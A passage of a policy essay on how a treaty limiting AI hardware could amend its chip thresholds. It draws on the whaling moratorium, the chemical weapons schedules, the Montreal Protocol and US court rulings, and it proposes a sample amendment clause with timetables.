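In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its own in stages by 1988, after the United States threatened its access to fishing in American waters. Norway kept its objection and legally resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

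Iceland had not objected to the moratorium. It left the convention in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

Norway objected to the International Whaling Commission's moratorium, so it could hunt whales commercially and remain a member. Japan had withdrawn its objection and had to leave the commission to resume commercial whaling. The best argument for opt-outs in a treaty on AI hardware is that they can keep states in the treaty. A state that opts out of one threshold still admits inspectors and reports its larger clusters, but if the treaty allows no opt-outs, a state that can't accept a change might leave altogether.

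But an opt-out would do more damage under an AI treaty than it does in whaling. Norway's opt-out exempts only Norwegian whalers, whereas a developer anywhere could rent chips in a country that had opted out, train a model there and copy it home. The lower threshold would then restrict only developers who chose to obey it. Governments could restrict such rentals, as the United States did in November 2026, but they would then have to monitor remote use as well as hardware.

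| Change | Majority or objections | Dates | Time taken | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents added to the chemical schedules | No objection, or else two-thirds of those voting (adopted by consensus) | Proposed October 2018, in force June 2020 | 600 days | All Parties |
| Methyl bromide added to the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of those voting, then 20 ratifications | Adopted November 1992, in force June 1994 | Almost 19 months | Those that ratified |
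| Methyl bromide phase-out tightened | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of developed and developing countries | Adopted September 1997 | 6 months from notification | All Parties |
| Hydrofluorocarbons added to the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of those voting, then 20 ratifications | Adopted October 2016, in force January 2019 | More than 26 months | Those that ratified |
| Any change to the explosives annex | Fewer than five objections | Fixed periods only | At least 360 days | All except objectors |
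| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters of votes cast | Adopted July 1982, applied from the 1985–86 season | About three years | All except objectors |

### What an American court would enforce

A change can bind a state under international law without binding anyone inside it. In its guidance on the new nerve agents, the OPCW reminded governments to check whether their own laws needed updating. National practice can also make the effective date unclear. Article XV makes a change effective for all Parties at the same time, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, eight months after the date the OPCW announced.

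The 2006 American case on methyl bromide shows how far the two can diverge. The Protocol let the Parties grant exemptions after the 2005 phase-out for uses they agreed were critical. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes. It could produce or import up to 7,659 tonnes of this and had to take the rest from existing stocks. Their decisions also called on governments to consider available stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had permitted the full 7,659 tonnes, even though American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption.

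The D.C. Circuit dismissed this claim because it held that the Parties' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce, so it did not decide whether the EPA had followed them. If they were enforceable law, the judges reasoned, Congress had either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court interpreted the decisions as political commitments to avoid ruling on whether the Constitution permits either. If the members of a fuel-saving treaty later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the court said, nobody would think that American traffic law had changed.

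The ruling is less of an obstacle to a chip treaty than it first appears, because the court distinguished decisions from adjustments. Congress had already provided for adjustments in the Clean Air Act, which defined the Protocol to include any that the Parties adopted. A treaty on AI hardware could make each new threshold a formal adjustment, and Congress could pass a similar law. But Congress could also limit that commitment, as it did after the 1997 adjustment, when it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule for methyl bromide as it stood on 21 October 1998, and nothing stricter. If it did the same with the chip threshold in force on the day of ratification, any later reduction would need a new act of Congress.

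The judges also objected that the Parties' decisions filled gaps in the Protocol instead of interpreting its words. They called the clause on critical uses an "agreement to agree". A treaty that left the meaning of "AI chip" entirely to a future annex, as the MIRI draft does, would invite the same criticism. An agency decision would probably be stronger if the main text already defined the term and the agency only changed a figure.

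Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), by a lawyer who had served on the US delegation to the Protocol's meetings, criticises the court for overlooking a third possibility, that a decision could bind the United States internationally even if American courts couldn't apply it. Under a chip treaty, the United States would then break its obligations if it ignored a new threshold, but only other governments could do anything about it. The concurring judge left open whether an international tribunal's judgment would have more force. In 2008, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not directly enforceable either, unless Congress had made it so.

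The most practical solution is a law that orders the Commerce Department to adopt each approved change as its own regulation by a fixed date. The department could act quickly enough, since it brought its November 2026 rule into force three days after filing it. But the United States would still control the final step, and a later Congress could repeal the law. China would presumably want to know what would happen to its own obligations if the department missed the date.

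### The Senate's condition on new chemicals

The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, and two of them concern later changes to the treaty. Any amendment to the main text must come back to the Senate as a new treaty. For additions to the chemical schedules, the Senate asked only for information and consultation.

The President must tell the Senate's foreign relations committee about a proposed addition within ten days of its circulation. A report is due within 60 days of circulation or 30 days of a favourable recommendation by the Executive Council, whichever comes first. It must assess the costs to American industry, the effect on national security and any new inspection duties. Before the Council acts, the President must also consult the Senate on whether the United States should object.

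In 2019, the Senate's condition also helped outsiders learn the details of Russia's proposal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, the OPCW had not published them, and they became public when the US Commerce Department asked companies how the additions would affect them. The department's notice, which cited the condition, appeared in the Federal Register in August, three months before the Conference voted.

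The Senate thus accepted that others could extend a list of banned chemicals without its consent. That is encouraging for a treaty on AI hardware, but few American companies had a legitimate use for nerve agents. Senators would hear from far more constituents about a change that affected data centres, universities and computer shops. They might insist that the President use the American veto in the Council unless the Senate had approved the change, which would bring back the delays of ratification.

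### A clause for AI hardware

The following clause combines parts of these precedents. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The technical body shall publish every proposed change to the hardware annex, with its evidence and a list of the products affected.
2. Any Party, company or person may comment. The technical body shall answer the main points before the Council decides.
3. A change that the Council approves shall bind all Parties unless five or more object. If they do, a conference of the Parties shall meet within 30 days and decide by two-thirds of those voting.
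4. Anyone who owned the hardware before the proposal appeared may continue to use it lawfully, but must meet the new duties within 120 days after the change takes effect. Hardware bought later must comply from the day the change takes effect.
5. A lower threshold for hardware already in the annex shall follow the short timetable, and a new type of device the long one.

| Step | Lower threshold | New type of device |
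|---|---|---|
| Proposal appears | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Comments close | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| Council decides | Day 45 | Day 90 |
| Objections close | Day 75 | Day 180 |
| Change takes effect | Day 90 | Day 360 |
| Existing hardware must comply | Day 210 | Day 480 |

The long timetable takes about as long as an unopposed change to the chemical schedules. Even the short one would be too slow for an emergency, so the Director-General would still need the thirty-day power.

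Publishing a proposal gives buyers a chance to stockpile chips before the change takes effect. The clause is meant to prevent this by giving no extra time to anyone who buys after day 0. But this can hurt sales, because customers may put off buying a chip while a proposal is pending, even if the Council eventually rejects it. A government could also propose a change just to damage a rival's chipmaker. Some evidence would have to stay secret, so people would be commenting without seeing the full case for the change.

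Inviting comments would favour companies that employ lawyers and engineers to write them. A university might not notice the proposal within 30 days. The technical body would also have only 15 days to reply, whereas the Commerce Department took a year to reply to 43 comments on its 2022 rules. The agency could meet the deadline only with a large staff or short answers, and critics would say that short answers made the consultation a formality.

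The objection rule treats silence as consent, which is hard on a small foreign ministry with 30 days to study a technical text. Requiring five objections prevents one state from forcing a vote as Russia did, but a large state could probably persuade four others to join it. The conference would then delay the change by about a month instead of eight. The more serious problem is that the United States or China could lose the conference vote over its own data centres. Either would probably demand a veto at the conference as well as in the Council, and could then use five objections to reopen a decision it had already accepted in the Council.

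The time allowed for existing hardware will seem too long to some people and too short to others. Sixteen H100s would take two years to complete a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits, so they could complete 29 per cent of one between day 0 and day 210. If the agency had lowered the threshold because a new method made chips twice as useful, the work done in those 210 days would equal 57 per cent of a prohibited run under the old method. But a hospital with 16 H100s might struggle to find space in a monitored data centre within 120 days. The clause could require owners to declare their chips within 30 days and allow longer for the move, so that inspectors would at least know where the chips were.

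Parties will argue over which of the two timetables applies. MIRI's memory test, for example, adds a limit to hardware that the definition already covers, but it could also extend the definition to desktop computers that nobody had thought of as AI hardware. Drafters could let any five Parties move a disputed proposal to the long timetable, though that would give opponents an easy way to delay it.

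Another problem with a faster route only for tightening is that new types of device could be more urgent. If a company built a powerful AI processor that the treaty's measure didn't cover, it could sell the processor for almost a year after the agency first proposed to cover it. The emergency power in the MIRI draft wouldn't help, since it doesn't extend to the definition of an AI chip. Extending it would solve this problem, but a Director-General could then bring a new kind of device under inspection overnight, which is the power legislators would be most reluctant to give.
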